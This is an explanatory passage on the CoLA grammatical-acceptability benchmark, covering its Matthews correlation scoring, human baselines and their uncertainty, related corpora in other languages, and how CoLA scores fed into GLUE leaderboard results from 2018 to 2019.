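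Some in-domain sentences closely resemble training sentences, because linguists print examples in groups that differ by a word or two, and a random split puts members of one group on both sides. For example, "\*many evidence was provided" is in the training set and "\*many information was provided" is in the in-domain development set, both from Kim and Sells's textbook. The two jeweller sentences above are split in the same way. A model can sometimes get such a sentence right because it resembles a training sentence, though in the jeweller case the resemblance would lead it to the wrong answer. The out-of-domain score is therefore better evidence of general knowledge of English.

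*The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018), the notes distributed with the data, describes a public release of 9,594 sentences. Warstadt and colleagues withheld the other 1,063, which make up the two test sets. The public files also include the mark each sentence's original author gave it, so a researcher can still tell "?\*" from a plain star.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses the same sentences but combines the in-domain and out-of-domain test sets and reports one score for all 1,063 sentences. A GLUE score therefore does not show how much worse a model does on sentences from unfamiliar publications.

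### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Warstadt and colleagues scored models on CoLA with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and GLUE did the same. They chose it over accuracy, the share of sentences that a model labels correctly, because about 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable. A program that labels every sentence acceptable therefore has an accuracy of about 70%. Brian Matthews introduced the coefficient in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structures.

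The MCC depends on four counts. TP is the number of acceptable sentences that the model accepts, and FN the number it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of unacceptable sentences that it rejects, and FP the number it wrongly accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The numerator is the product of the counts of the two kinds of correct answer, minus the product of the counts of the two kinds of mistake. The denominator keeps the result between −1, when every answer is wrong, and 1, when every answer is right. Uninformed guessing scores 0 on average. Chicco and Jurman (2020) explain in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that the formula is a special case of the Pearson correlation. Correlating the model's answers with the labels, with 1 for "acceptable" and 0 for "unacceptable", gives the same number.

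Suppose a test has 700 acceptable and 300 unacceptable sentences, and a model correctly labels 650 of the acceptable ones and 210 of the unacceptable ones. Its accuracy is 860 out of 1,000, or 86%. TP is 650, FN is 50, TN is 210 and FP is 90, so the numerator is 650 × 210 − 90 × 50 = 132,000. The denominator is √(740 × 700 × 300 × 260), or about 201,000. The MCC is therefore about 0.66.

The table compares this model with three other ways of answering the same 1,000 sentences.

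| Way of answering | Acceptable sentences right | Unacceptable sentences right | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 650 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 86% | 0.66 |
| Right on 70% of each kind | 490 of 700 | 210 of 300 | 70% | 0.37 |
| Always "acceptable" | 700 of 700 | 0 of 300 | 70% | 0 |
| Tossing a coin (on average) | 350 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 50% | 0 |

The second and third rows have the same accuracy, but only the second shows any ability to tell good sentences from bad. The F1 score, another common measure, would not solve this problem because it does not count the unacceptable sentences that a model correctly rejects. It would give 0.82 out of 1 to the program that always answers "acceptable".

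Strictly, the formula gives no result for that program. The program never answers "unacceptable", so TN and FN are both 0 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Chicco and Jurman replace the zeros with a very small number and show that the result approaches 0 as that number shrinks. A score of 0 is therefore reasonable, and it fits the intuition that the program has learned nothing.

### What the first models scored

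Warstadt and colleagues also built CoLA in 2018 to help test Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Chomsky had argued that children could not learn a grammar as rich as theirs from what they hear alone, so humans must be born with some knowledge of what grammars are like. A network that started with no knowledge of grammar, saw about as much language as a child, and still judged sentences as well as people would be evidence against this.

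They therefore limited most of their models to about 100 million words of ordinary text without grammatical annotation. Extrapolating from research on children in affluent families, they estimate that a child hears that many words by about age nine.

Most of their models used the pretraining described earlier, in which a network learns to tell real sentences from fake ones. The real sentences came from the British National Corpus. A language model generated some of the fakes, such as "either excessive tenure does not threaten a value to death", and a program made the others by shuffling the words or phrases of real sentences. Most fakes were unacceptable, though shuffling a sentence can produce good English. Warstadt and colleagues then kept the network's weights fixed while training the small classifier on CoLA.

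They tried different ways of representing individual words in the network's input. One version learned the representations from scratch, and another used GloVe, a ready-made set computed from 6 billion words. The version that worked best took its representations from a language model trained on the same 100 million words, so each word's representation depended on the words before it.

For comparison, they tested a classifier that ignored word order and the threshold method of Lau and colleagues, which scores sentences by their probability.

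| Model | In-domain accuracy | In-domain MCC | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that ignores word order | 50% | 0.063 | 48% | 0.096 |
| Four-word n-gram model, SLOR and threshold | 64% | 0.223 | 65% | 0.042 |
| Recurrent language model, Word LP Min-1 and threshold | 65% | 0.253 | 71% | 0.238 |
| Real/fake network, words learned from scratch | 72% | 0.261 | 68% | 0.186 |
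| Real/fake network with GloVe | 71% | 0.300 | 61% | 0.135 |
| Real/fake network with language-model representations | 77% | 0.341 | 73% | 0.281 |

The best model scored far below the linguistics students who judged a sample of the corpus, and it was only a few points more accurate than always answering "acceptable". The recurrent language model in the third row had a lower in-domain accuracy than that baseline, but its MCC of 0.253 shows that its answers contained information about acceptability.

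Small differences in the table mean little, because random guessing on 530 sentences would give MCCs with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The model that ignores word order scored 0.063, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, while a score of 0.341 is clearly better. The first two networks trained on real and fake sentences scored 0.261 and 0.300 in-domain, which is too close to rank them with confidence.

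All three networks did worse on sentences from publications they had not seen in training, and the GloVe version's score fell by more than half. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had partly learned the phenomena in the training set instead of English in general. As evidence, they said that the models using only probabilities, which had not been trained on CoLA, scored about the same on the in-domain and out-of-domain sets. The recurrent language model did, but the four-word model's score fell from 0.223 to 0.042. Some of the drop may therefore come from the out-of-domain sentences being harder for certain models.

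The GloVe result is relevant to the argument about children because the kind of training mattered more than the number of words. GloVe was trained on 60 times as much text as the language model, but its representations were less useful for CoLA.

Warstadt and colleagues also looked at the five largest in-domain publications separately. The best model scored 0.49 on Ross's dissertation but only 0.11 on Adger's graduate textbook. Each score is based on 50 to 110 development sentences, and with 50 sentences, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 0.14. They suspected that at least some of the differences were quirks of individual models.

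The models needed only 300 labelled sentences to learn much of what they learned from CoLA, but they are still not comparable to children. Some of those sentences were unacceptable, and unacceptable examples play no apparent role in how children learn to speak. Warstadt and colleagues accept that a classifier trained on such examples could not refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus by succeeding. Their models' failure did not confirm the argument either, because better networks might have done well without built-in grammar, and nobody had shown that adding it would close the gap.

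### Is the MCC the right score?

The MCC compares yes-or-no answers with yes-or-no labels, but a language model produces probabilities. Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, object that converting probabilities into yes-or-no answers discards information and requires a cutoff that is hard to justify. Suppose a model scores every acceptable sentence 0.4 and every unacceptable one 0.1. The model separates the two kinds perfectly, but its MCC is 0 with a cutoff at 0.5, because it rejects every sentence, and 1 with a cutoff at 0.3.

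Warstadt and colleagues set a cutoff for probability scores by cross-validation, a method that needs many labelled sentences. Niu and Penn were also interested in tests made of many small sets, each with only a few sentences about one construction. In one such set, they placed the cutoff at the average score, and two grammatical sentences with unusual scores greatly reduced the MCC.

They propose the point-biserial correlation instead, which compares the labels with the scores directly:

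r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ and M₀ are the average scores of the acceptable and unacceptable sentences, s is the standard deviation of all the scores, and p is the share of acceptable sentences. The formula needs no cutoff, and in the example above it gives 1. Like the MCC, it is a form of the Pearson correlation, and the two formulas give the same number if the scores are all 0 or 1.

Niu and Penn measured how well scores from four kinds of language model correlated with CoLA's labels, without training the models on those labels. Most correlations were close to 0. An older recurrent network reached 0.19, and GPT-2 reached 0.27 with the most favourable correction for sentence length and word frequency. Changing capital letters to lower case reduced GPT-2's correlation by about as much as replacing its largest version (1,542 million weights) with its smallest (117 million).

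They then had a linguist divide the first 2,010 sentences of CoLA into groups that each illustrate one phenomenon, often with similar words. GPT-2's median correlation was as high as 0.71 within groups that had both acceptable and unacceptable sentences. This might mean that its scores match acceptability better when the comparison is controlled, but Niu and Penn point out that most of the groups were very small. In a group of one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence, the correlation is 1 or −1 unless the scores are equal. In groups of more than four, GPT-2's median was between 0.28 and 0.45, depending on the version and the correction.

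Whether a sentence made sense affected its probability more than whether it was grammatical. Niu and Penn took 27 grammatical but nonsensical sentences, including "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and 36 ordinary sentences with the same sequences of parts of speech. GPT-2's uncorrected log probabilities had a correlation of about 0.76 with the group a sentence belonged to, much higher than any correlation it achieved on CoLA as a whole. They concluded that it was premature to treat language models' probabilities as a scale of grammaticality.

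Niu and Penn asked how well raw probabilities track acceptability, and the point-biserial correlation suits that question. CoLA in GLUE instead tests how well a system classifies sentences after training on 8,551 labelled examples, and setting the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable is part of the task. The system submits yes-or-no answers, so the scorer has only one set of four counts and no cutoff to choose. People can also take the same test without expressing their judgements as probabilities. Niu and Penn acknowledge that the best classifiers were still those trained for the purpose, and by 2020 these had reached an MCC of about 0.70.

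A score based on probabilities might add little for such classifiers. The versions of BERT that Vázquez Martínez fine-tuned on CoLA rarely gave intermediate scores. When nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, the point-biserial correlation and the MCC are almost equal.

Chicco and Jurman, who recommend the MCC, drew much the same distinction in 2020. They advised using it when a cutoff exists, and otherwise using measures that combine the results of all possible cutoffs. One of these is the ROC AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. But in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they argued that the MCC should be the standard measure for all yes-or-no classification.

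Another weakness of the MCC is that it depends on the mix of sentences in the test as well as on the model, as Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) show in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. The model in the worked example accepted 93% of the acceptable sentences and rejected 70% of the unacceptable ones. If it did equally well on a test where 95% of the sentences were acceptable, its MCC would fall from 0.66 to 0.45. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on acceptable and on unacceptable sentences, would stay at 81%.

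Two models can be compared by their MCC on the same CoLA test set, but an MCC from CoLA is hard to compare with one from another collection, where linguists may have included more or fewer unacceptable examples. MCC also doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake, so a model that accepts too many sentences can have the same MCC as one that rejects too many.

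## How well do people do on the test?

People score well below perfect on CoLA. Its two human baselines come from groups that judged samples of its sentences, five linguistics students in 2018 and a set of paid online workers in 2019. Their majority answers had MCCs of 0.713 and 0.664 against the linguists' labels. These low scores are odd because speakers' judgements define acceptability, and the reasons for them affect how to interpret a higher score from a model.

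### The linguistics students

Warstadt and colleagues asked five linguistics PhD students, all native English speakers, to judge 200 sentences from CoLA's development set one at a time as acceptable or unacceptable. Half the sentences were in-domain and half out-of-domain. The aim was to estimate an upper limit for models and to see how well other people's judgements reproduce CoLA's labels.

The average student agreed with CoLA's labels on 86.1% of the sentences, with an MCC of 0.697. The students' majority answers agreed on 87%, with an MCC of 0.713. Voting removes slips that only one or two students made, so the small gain suggests that such slips were not the main cause of disagreement.

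The students' majority judgement scored higher on the out-of-domain sentences (0.815) than on the in-domain ones (0.695), whereas the trained models of 2018 did worse on them. This makes it less likely that the models' scores fell because the out-of-domain sentences are harder in general. But the evidence is weak, because each half had only 100 sentences. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since agreement of 87% on one half and 91% on the other should average 89%.

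### The crowdworkers

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on all nine GLUE tasks, to see how far the best model fell short of them. They hired workers through Hybrid, an online platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For CoLA, they drew 500 test sentences at random, had five workers judge each one, and used the majority answer.

Workers had to treat each item as something a person had said and decide whether that person was a native speaker of English, judging fluency and ignoring the topic. The instructions did not mention linguistics. Their examples of incorrect sentences included "Sue gave to Bill a book" and "The problem perceives easily", and their correct examples included "Where did you go and who ate what?"

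This is a sensible way to put the question to people who have never studied syntax, but linguists ask a slightly different one. Many of their examples are possible sentences that hardly anybody would say. For instance, CoLA labels "The men would have been all working" as acceptable, but a worker listening for fluency could easily reject it.

Before the main task, each worker practised on 20 development sentences and could press a button to see the labels. Workers who got fewer than 65% right could not continue. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a worker who answered "correct" every time would have passed about three times in four. Workers could also change their answers after seeing the labels. Nangia and Bowman acknowledge both weaknesses and say they meant the threshold only to encourage a reasonable effort. Majority voting limits the effect of any one careless worker.

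On GLUE's scale, which multiplies the MCC by 100, the workers scored 66.4 and the students 71.3. Nangia and Bowman attribute the gap to the students' expertise and call the workers' score a conservative estimate that people with more training could beat. They point out that the workers had seen only 20 labelled examples, whereas BERT trains on all 8,551 in CoLA's training set. BERT scored 60.5 with the full set, 49.0 with 1,000 examples and 37.2 with 500.

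### Why speakers disagree with the labels

The students' majority contradicted CoLA's label on 13% of the sentences, or about 26 of the 200. Some of these labels are wrong because of copying errors. Warstadt and colleagues extracted many examples from PDF files with character-recognition software, which can garble a word or lose the star. They estimate that this affects 1–2% of the corpus, but the estimate is rough because it rests on only two to four of the 200 sentences.

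They allow two percentage points for these errors and attribute the other eleven to missing context or to differences of dialect between the linguist who wrote the example and the student who judged it. Both explanations are plausible. A linguist's article usually explains when an odd-sounding sentence would be natural, but CoLA keeps only the sentence. Without that context, a student may reject a borderline sentence that the linguist accepted. Some of the labels also go back to the 1960s, and the linguists did not all speak the same kind of English.

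But Warstadt and colleagues calculated the eleven points by subtraction, and did not report which cause explains which sentence. Some of the disagreements may instead be students' mistakes, or judgements that linguists themselves would dispute. The students disagreed with CoLA more often than naive participants had disagreed with the paired examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, but Warstadt and colleagues note that choosing the better of two sentences is arguably easier than judging one alone.

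The students agreed with one another more than with CoLA's labels. On average, a student's answers matched the group's majority on 93% of sentences (MCC 0.852) and the labels on 86.1% (MCC 0.697). Part of this gap arises because each student's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people tossing coins would match their majority 69% of the time. Still, the students evidently shared many judgements that contradict the labels, and individual carelessness cannot explain this.

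### Sentences on which all five workers agreed

Nangia and Bowman looked for the causes of disagreement by keeping only the sentences on which all five workers gave the same answer. This should filter out sentences that the instructions did not prepare people for and sentences that are difficult in themselves. To separate the two causes, they also scored BERT on this subset. BERT had learned what CoLA counts as acceptable from thousands of labels, so difficult sentences could have lowered its score but unclear instructions could not.

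| Sentences | People | BERT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 66.4 | 60.5 | 5.9 |
| All five workers agreed | 83.6 | 69.2 | 14.4 |

BERT's score rose by almost 9 points, so some of the discarded sentences were probably difficult for anyone. People's score rose about twice as much, by 17 points. Nangia and Bowman take gains of this kind as a sign that imprecise guidelines had lowered people's scores. They argue this mainly for two GLUE paraphrase tasks, whose labels were hard to explain in instructions.

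Selecting sentences by the workers' agreement favours the workers, so the wider gap does not show that people are 14 points better than BERT. The selection removes the three-to-two votes, in which the majority is most likely to be wrong, but it does not remove the sentences on which BERT was unsure. A fairer comparison would also select sentences by BERT's confidence.

Even on the sentences where all five workers agreed with each other, people scored an MCC of only 83.6 out of 100. If about 70% of these sentences are acceptable, as in the whole corpus, and people make the two kinds of mistake equally often, then all five workers contradicted the label on about 7% of the sentences. Five people are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident that often. More likely causes are wrong labels, differences of dialect, and the gap between sounding fluent and being possible.

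### How exact are the human scores?

Neither human baseline came with a margin of error. This is usual, according to Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, who say that many studies compare MCCs without asking whether the difference could be chance. They derive a way to calculate the margin. It treats the test sentences as a random sample from a larger population. The shares of the four outcomes (TP, FP, FN and TN) in the sample will differ a little from those in the population, and the method estimates how far such differences move the MCC. The standard error, the typical distance between the sample's score and the population's, is

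SE = √(gᵀΣg / n)

Here n is the number of sentences, g lists how fast the MCC changes as each of the four shares changes, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the shares for a single sentence. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

Nangia and Bowman did not publish the four counts for their workers, so the margin of error can only be approximated. The model in the earlier worked example had an MCC of 0.66, almost the same as the workers'. Using that model's proportions of right and wrong answers for 500 sentences gives a standard error of about 0.037. The workers' 66.4 has a margin of roughly 7 points either way, from about 59 to 74.

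Itaya and colleagues warn that this simple interval can be inaccurate because the scores of repeated samples do not spread evenly around the true value. They also give a version that first stretches the scale near its ends. For the workers, this version gives a similar range, about 59 to 73.

A similar approximation for the students, who judged only 200 sentences, gives a standard error of about 0.054 and a margin of 11 points, so their score lies between about 61 and 82. The two ranges overlap so much that the 4.9-point difference could easily be chance. These two scores are therefore not good evidence for Nangia and Bowman's view that expertise helps, though they may well be right.

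The margin of error depends on what the score is meant to estimate. It is 7 points if the score estimates how people would do on CoLA-like sentences in general. Leaderboards, however, rank models on 1,063 particular test sentences, and the workers judged nearly half of these. If the score only estimates what the same workers would have got on all 1,063, the margin is about 5 points. That is still larger than many of the differences used to support claims about people and models. The 5-point margin also excludes variation between people, since another group of workers would have given somewhat different answers to the same sentences.

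### Are human baselines fair to people?

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) found similar problems with the human scores for SuperGLUE and for SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (NLU stands for natural language understanding). They did not look at CoLA, but they criticise a SuperGLUE score that Nangia and Bowman measured with the same procedure they used for CoLA, on a task that asks whether one text implies another. Most of their objections therefore apply to CoLA's baseline too.

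One objection to comparing people with models is that they often answer different questions. On seven of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, people judged only a sample of the test set, in one case 3% of it, while models answered all of it. CoLA's sample is better than most, since people judged 500 of its 1,063 test sentences. A second objection is that benchmark builders combine people's answers in different ways, sometimes taking a majority vote and sometimes averaging individual scores. The majority of five speakers is harder for a model to beat than a typical one of them. On CoLA, the choice changed the students' score by less than 2 points overall but by nearly 8 on the out-of-domain half.

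Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay also lowered some scores. Workers on one SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour, whereas Nangia and Bowman paid about $17 on average for the main tasks and $7.60 for practice.

The complaint most relevant to acceptability is that papers poorly document who took the test. Warstadt and colleagues state that their students were native speakers, but Nangia and Bowman do not say whether their workers were, or how many of them judged CoLA. A judgement from somebody who learned English as an adult is weaker evidence of what native speakers accept. Documentation is still poor in the neighbouring field of benchmarks that combine images and text. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 publications on such benchmarks. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

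Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman performance lack adequate support. They add that nobody has shown the opposite either, because the right comparisons have not been run. They recommend, among other things, better training and pay for the people tested, and releasing every individual answer so that others can recalculate the score. Warstadt and colleagues had already released the students' answers.

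### What can "above human" mean?

A model that scores above 66.4 on CoLA has agreed with the linguists' labels more often than one particular group of workers did. It may be better at recognising fine distinctions in English, or less prone to lapses of attention. But it has also had thousands of labelled examples to learn how linguists use the star, and about half of the test sentences come from the same publications as its training examples. It may have learned the habits of particular authors, or even their errors. If nearly all native speakers accept a sentence that CoLA labels unacceptable, a model can outscore them on that sentence by repeating the label.

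A score above the baseline therefore shows closer agreement with one set of experts, but it cannot by itself show that a model judges English better than its speakers do. That agreement is an achievement if the experts see distinctions that other people miss, but much less of one if the labels are mistaken or idiosyncratic.

Someya, Sugimoto and Oseki (2023) unintentionally show how much the human score depends on the answer key in *JCoLA*, a Japanese counterpart of CoLA. Its in-domain sentences come from textbooks and handbooks, and its out-of-domain sentences from journal articles. The majority judgement of online workers matched the linguists' judgement on 79.5% of 200 in-domain sentences and on 78% of all 1,751 journal sentences. Someya and colleagues then deleted the 380 journal sentences on which the two differed, so the majority matches the label on every journal sentence that remains.

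| Japanese test | Workers' majority | Single worker (average) | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and handbooks | 0.437 | 0.384 | 0.461 |
| Journal articles, after deletions | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.507 |

The workers' MCC on the journal sentences is perfect because of the deletions. The same model scored higher than people on the textbook sentences and far lower on the journal ones. Someya and colleagues read the journal result as a sign that models may not capture the complex phenomena that theorists study. That may be true, but the deletions would have put people well ahead anyway.

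Another approach is to keep both sets of judgements. *Revisiting Acceptability Judgements* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoLAC, a corpus of 7,495 Chinese sentences from a textbook, a handbook and 68 journal articles. Each sentence has one label from the linguist who published it and one from native speakers of Mandarin. For most of the corpus, at least five speakers rated each sentence from 1 (very unnatural) to 4 (very natural), and Hu and colleagues converted the average into a label of acceptable or unacceptable. In all, 485 people took part.

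Hu and colleagues use the crowd label as the correct answer. They argue that a linguist's label reflects grammaticality, while ordinary speakers' ratings are closer to acceptability. In one of their examples, a linguist had accepted a colloquial sentence meaning roughly "Zhangsan's face is a bit red", but all six speakers who rated it found it unacceptable. The Russian corpus described in *RuCoLA* (2022) uses both expert and non-expert judgements. Its in-domain labels come from linguistic publications, while for the out-of-domain sentences non-experts gave the first judgements and people with linguistic training reviewed them.

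When the labels come from a crowd, the human score measures how well individuals agree with the group. Hu and colleagues compared each participant's answers with the final crowd labels, which that participant had helped to decide, and the average MCC was 65.11. They compare this with the average student's 69.7 on CoLA and infer that acceptability is a hard task on which individuals differ. The inference may be sound, but the 69.7 measures the students' agreement with outside linguists. A closer comparison is the students' agreement with their own majority, which was 85.2. By that comparison, the Chinese participants agreed with one another much less. They were a far larger and more varied group, and most of them were presumably not linguists.

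Hu and colleagues trained a multilingual model on the crowd labels and tested it on the development sentences. The linguist and the crowd disagreed about 37% of the sentences the model got wrong, but only 15% of those it got right. So the model was more likely to fail on sentences that divide linguists from other speakers, and scoring it against a single answer key would count all of those failures as plain mistakes.

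## What part did the task play in GLUE, and how fast did scores rise?

CoLA made up one ninth of GLUE's overall score. On GLUE's scale, the best result on CoLA's hidden test set rose from 35.0 in 2018 to 71.6 in October 2019. Between late May and late July 2019, the leading systems passed the 66.4 scored by online workers.

### How GLUE combines its tasks

GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Wang and colleagues wanted it to reward models that apply what they learn from one task to others. They built it from nine existing datasets that researchers already considered challenging. Several had little training data, so Wang and colleagues expected that training a separate model from scratch for each task would be uncompetitive.

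| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable | 8,551 | 1,063 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,000 | 1,800 |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 | 1,700 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 | 391,000 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 7,000 | 1,400 |
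| MNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 | 20,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 | 5,400 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| WNLI | Whether a sentence with its pronoun replaced follows from the original | 634 | 146 |

Only CoLA and SST-2 use single sentences, and only CoLA is about grammatical form. The other eight tasks are about meaning.

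To enter GLUE's public leaderboard, a team runs its system on the test examples and uploads the answers to the website, which scores them. The labels of four test sets, including CoLA's, had never been public. The site also limits each user to two submissions a day, which makes it harder to adjust a system to the hidden labels by trial and error.

GLUE's overall score is the unweighted average of its nine task scores, so CoLA's 1,063 sentences count as much as QQP's 391,000 pairs. If a task has two measures, such as accuracy and F1, the site averages those first. The leaderboard shows separate MNLI scores for kinds of text that occur in the training data and kinds that do not, but only a combined score for CoLA.

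The average also mixes different scales. Uninformed guessing scores 0 on CoLA, but always giving the most common answer scores 65.1 on WNLI. Early systems scored much lower on CoLA than on most other tasks, so CoLA had more room to raise the average. From GLUE's best baseline to BERT, the average rose by 10.5 points, about 3 of which came from CoLA.

### What the average hides

A model's average GLUE score can rise while its score on one task falls. For their early baselines, Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on each task separately and also on all nine tasks together. Both versions used ELMo, ready-made word representations that depend on the surrounding words. The later version of the GLUE paper gives different figures for this comparison.

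| Version of the paper | Training | GLUE average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Each task separately | 64.8 | 35.0 |
| Early | All tasks together | 69.0 | 18.9 |
| Later | Each task separately | 66.5 | 35.0 |
| Later | All tasks together | 70.0 | 33.6 |

In the early version, joint training nearly halved the CoLA score, which lowered the average by 1.8 points. Gains of about 21 points on QNLI and 18 on STS-B more than offset this. A reader who saw only the averages would have concluded that joint training was better all round.

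In the later figures, joint training still raises the average, but most of the fall on CoLA is gone. The remaining drop of 1.4 points could easily be chance on 1,063 sentences. Almost every score of the jointly trained model differs between the two versions, so Wang and colleagues evidently retrained it. The average for separate training rose only because of QNLI, whose data they had revised. The old 18.9 still appears in the later version's picture of the leaderboard.

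The later version contains a better example of how an average can hide differences between tasks. GenSen, a ready-made system for turning sentences into lists of numbers, averaged 66.2, only 0.3 points below the best separately trained models. It could hardly judge acceptability, scoring 7.7 on CoLA against their 35.0, but it did much better than they did on similarity and RTE.

The same thing happened with stronger models. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) describes MT-DNN, a Microsoft system that starts from BERT and trains it on all the GLUE tasks together. After this joint training, MT-DNN averaged 81.7 to BERT's 80.5, but scored 58.9 on CoLA to BERT's 60.5. Further training on CoLA alone raised its CoLA score to 62.5. Its developers explained the lower score by saying that CoLA has little training data and is unlike the other tasks, so little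 carries over from them. The second reason is more convincing, because RTE has even less training data and gained 9 points from the joint training.

### The timeline of test scores

The table gives scores on the hidden test sets. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging them. Ensembles tend to score higher than their members, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of single models.

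| Date | System | Type | CoLA | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GLUE baseline, separate training | One model per task | 35.0 | 64.8 |
| 2018 | GLUE baseline, joint training | Single model | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| June 2018 | GPT | Single model | 45.4 | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | Single model | 60.5 | 80.5 |
| February 2019 | MT-DNN | Single model | 62.5 | 82.7 |
| April 2019 | MT-DNN with distillation | Single model | 65.4 | 83.7 |
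| May 2019 | BigBird | Apparently a single model | 65.4 | 83.9 |
| July 2019 | XLNet | Ensemble | 67.8 | 88.4 |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Ensemble | 67.8 | 88.5 |
| September 2019 | ALBERT | Ensemble | 69.1 | 89.4 |
| October 2019 | XLNet, later entry | Ensemble | 70.2 | not given |
| October 2019 | T5, largest version | Single model | 71.6 | 90.3 |

The largest jumps came in 2018, when researchers began to fine-tune large pretrained networks. OpenAI first trained GPT to predict the next word in thousands of unpublished books. Without this pretraining, the same network scored only 18.9 on CoLA.

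In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained their network in two sizes. The smaller version has nearly the same design as GPT, but GPT can use only the words to the left of the one it is processing. The smaller version scored 52.1 on CoLA, against GPT's 45.4. It was also trained on Wikipedia as well as books, so the difference may not be due to the design alone. The larger version, with about three times as many weights, scored 60.5. Devlin and colleagues report its average GLUE score as 82.1, leaving out WNLI, which they considered problematic. The official average was 80.5.

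A method called distillation added a few more points. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks via Knowledge Distillation for Natural Language Understanding*, trained ensembles of three models on each of four GLUE tasks. They then trained a single MT-DNN to match the ensembles' probabilities as well as the correct labels. If an ensemble gives a sentence a 70% chance of being positive, the single model learns that the case is uncertain.

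CoLA was not one of the four tasks, but its score rose from 61.5 to 65.4. Liu and colleagues credit distillation for the improvement over plain MT-DNN. Their score for the plain model is a point lower than in the earlier MT-DNN paper, so part of the gain may be ordinary variation. BigBird, which led the leaderboard when Nangia and Bowman compared models with people in May, was apparently an updated entry of the same model. Its scores on CoLA and several other tasks were identical.

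Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept the design of the larger BERT but trained it for longer on about twelve times as much text. They entered an ensemble of five to seven models for each GLUE task. They argued that data and training time might matter as much as the design changes other teams were promoting.

T5 gives the clearest evidence of how model size affected scores. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) trained versions ranging from 60 million to 11 billion weights. T5 produces text for every task, so for CoLA it reads "cola sentence:" followed by the sentence, and writes "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The smallest version scored 41.0 on CoLA and averaged 77.4 across the GLUE tasks, while the largest scored 71.6 and averaged 90.3. The smallest version did worse than GPT on CoLA, though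 its average was almost 5 points higher.

### Why the average kept rising

After May 2019, GLUE's average rose mainly because of tasks other than CoLA. RoBERTa's average was 4.6 points above BigBird's, and CoLA contributed less than 0.3 of those points. WNLI, which has 146 test examples, contributed about 2.7, as its score rose from 65.1 to 89.0. BigBird had done no better on WNLI than always giving the most common answer, while RoBERTa's developers used a reformatted version of the data that marks the pronoun.

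Ranking systems by CoLA could also reverse their order on the leaderboard. The RoBERTa paper lists four leading ensembles as of 25 July 2019:

| Ensemble | CoLA | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 68.6 | 86.3 |
| MT-DNN | 68.4 | 87.6 |
| XLNet | 67.8 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 67.8 | 88.5 |

The differences on CoLA are too small to show that ALICE was better at judging acceptability. If a model makes mistakes in the proportions of the earlier worked example, judging one more of the 1,063 sentences correctly raises its score by about a quarter of a point. ALICE's lead over RoBERTa therefore amounted to three or four sentences. In September, *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) listed ALICE at 69.2 and its own ensemble at 69.1, a smaller difference than one sentence normally makes.

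### Test scores and development scores

Many papers also report CoLA scores on the development set, which has public labels. These scores often appear in the same tables as test scores, so the two are easy to confuse.

| Model | Development score, single model | Test score | Type of test entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, larger version | 60.6 | 60.5 | Single model |
| MT-DNN | 63.5 | 62.5 | Single model |
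| RoBERTa | 68.0 | 67.8 | Ensemble |
| ALBERT | 71.4 | 69.1 | Ensemble |
| XLNet, later entry | 69.0 | 70.2 | Ensemble |

The figures for RoBERTa and ALBERT are medians of five runs, while *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) used the median of ten. An ensemble should normally beat a single model, but ALBERT's ensemble scored 2.3 points lower on the test set than the single model did on the development set. One likely reason is that tuning models on the development sentences tends to inflate their scores there. ALBERT's 71.4 is a development-set score, so it does not show that the model matched T5's 71.6 on the test set. It is also not comparable with the online workers' score, because they judged test sentences.

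### When the leaderboard stopped mattering

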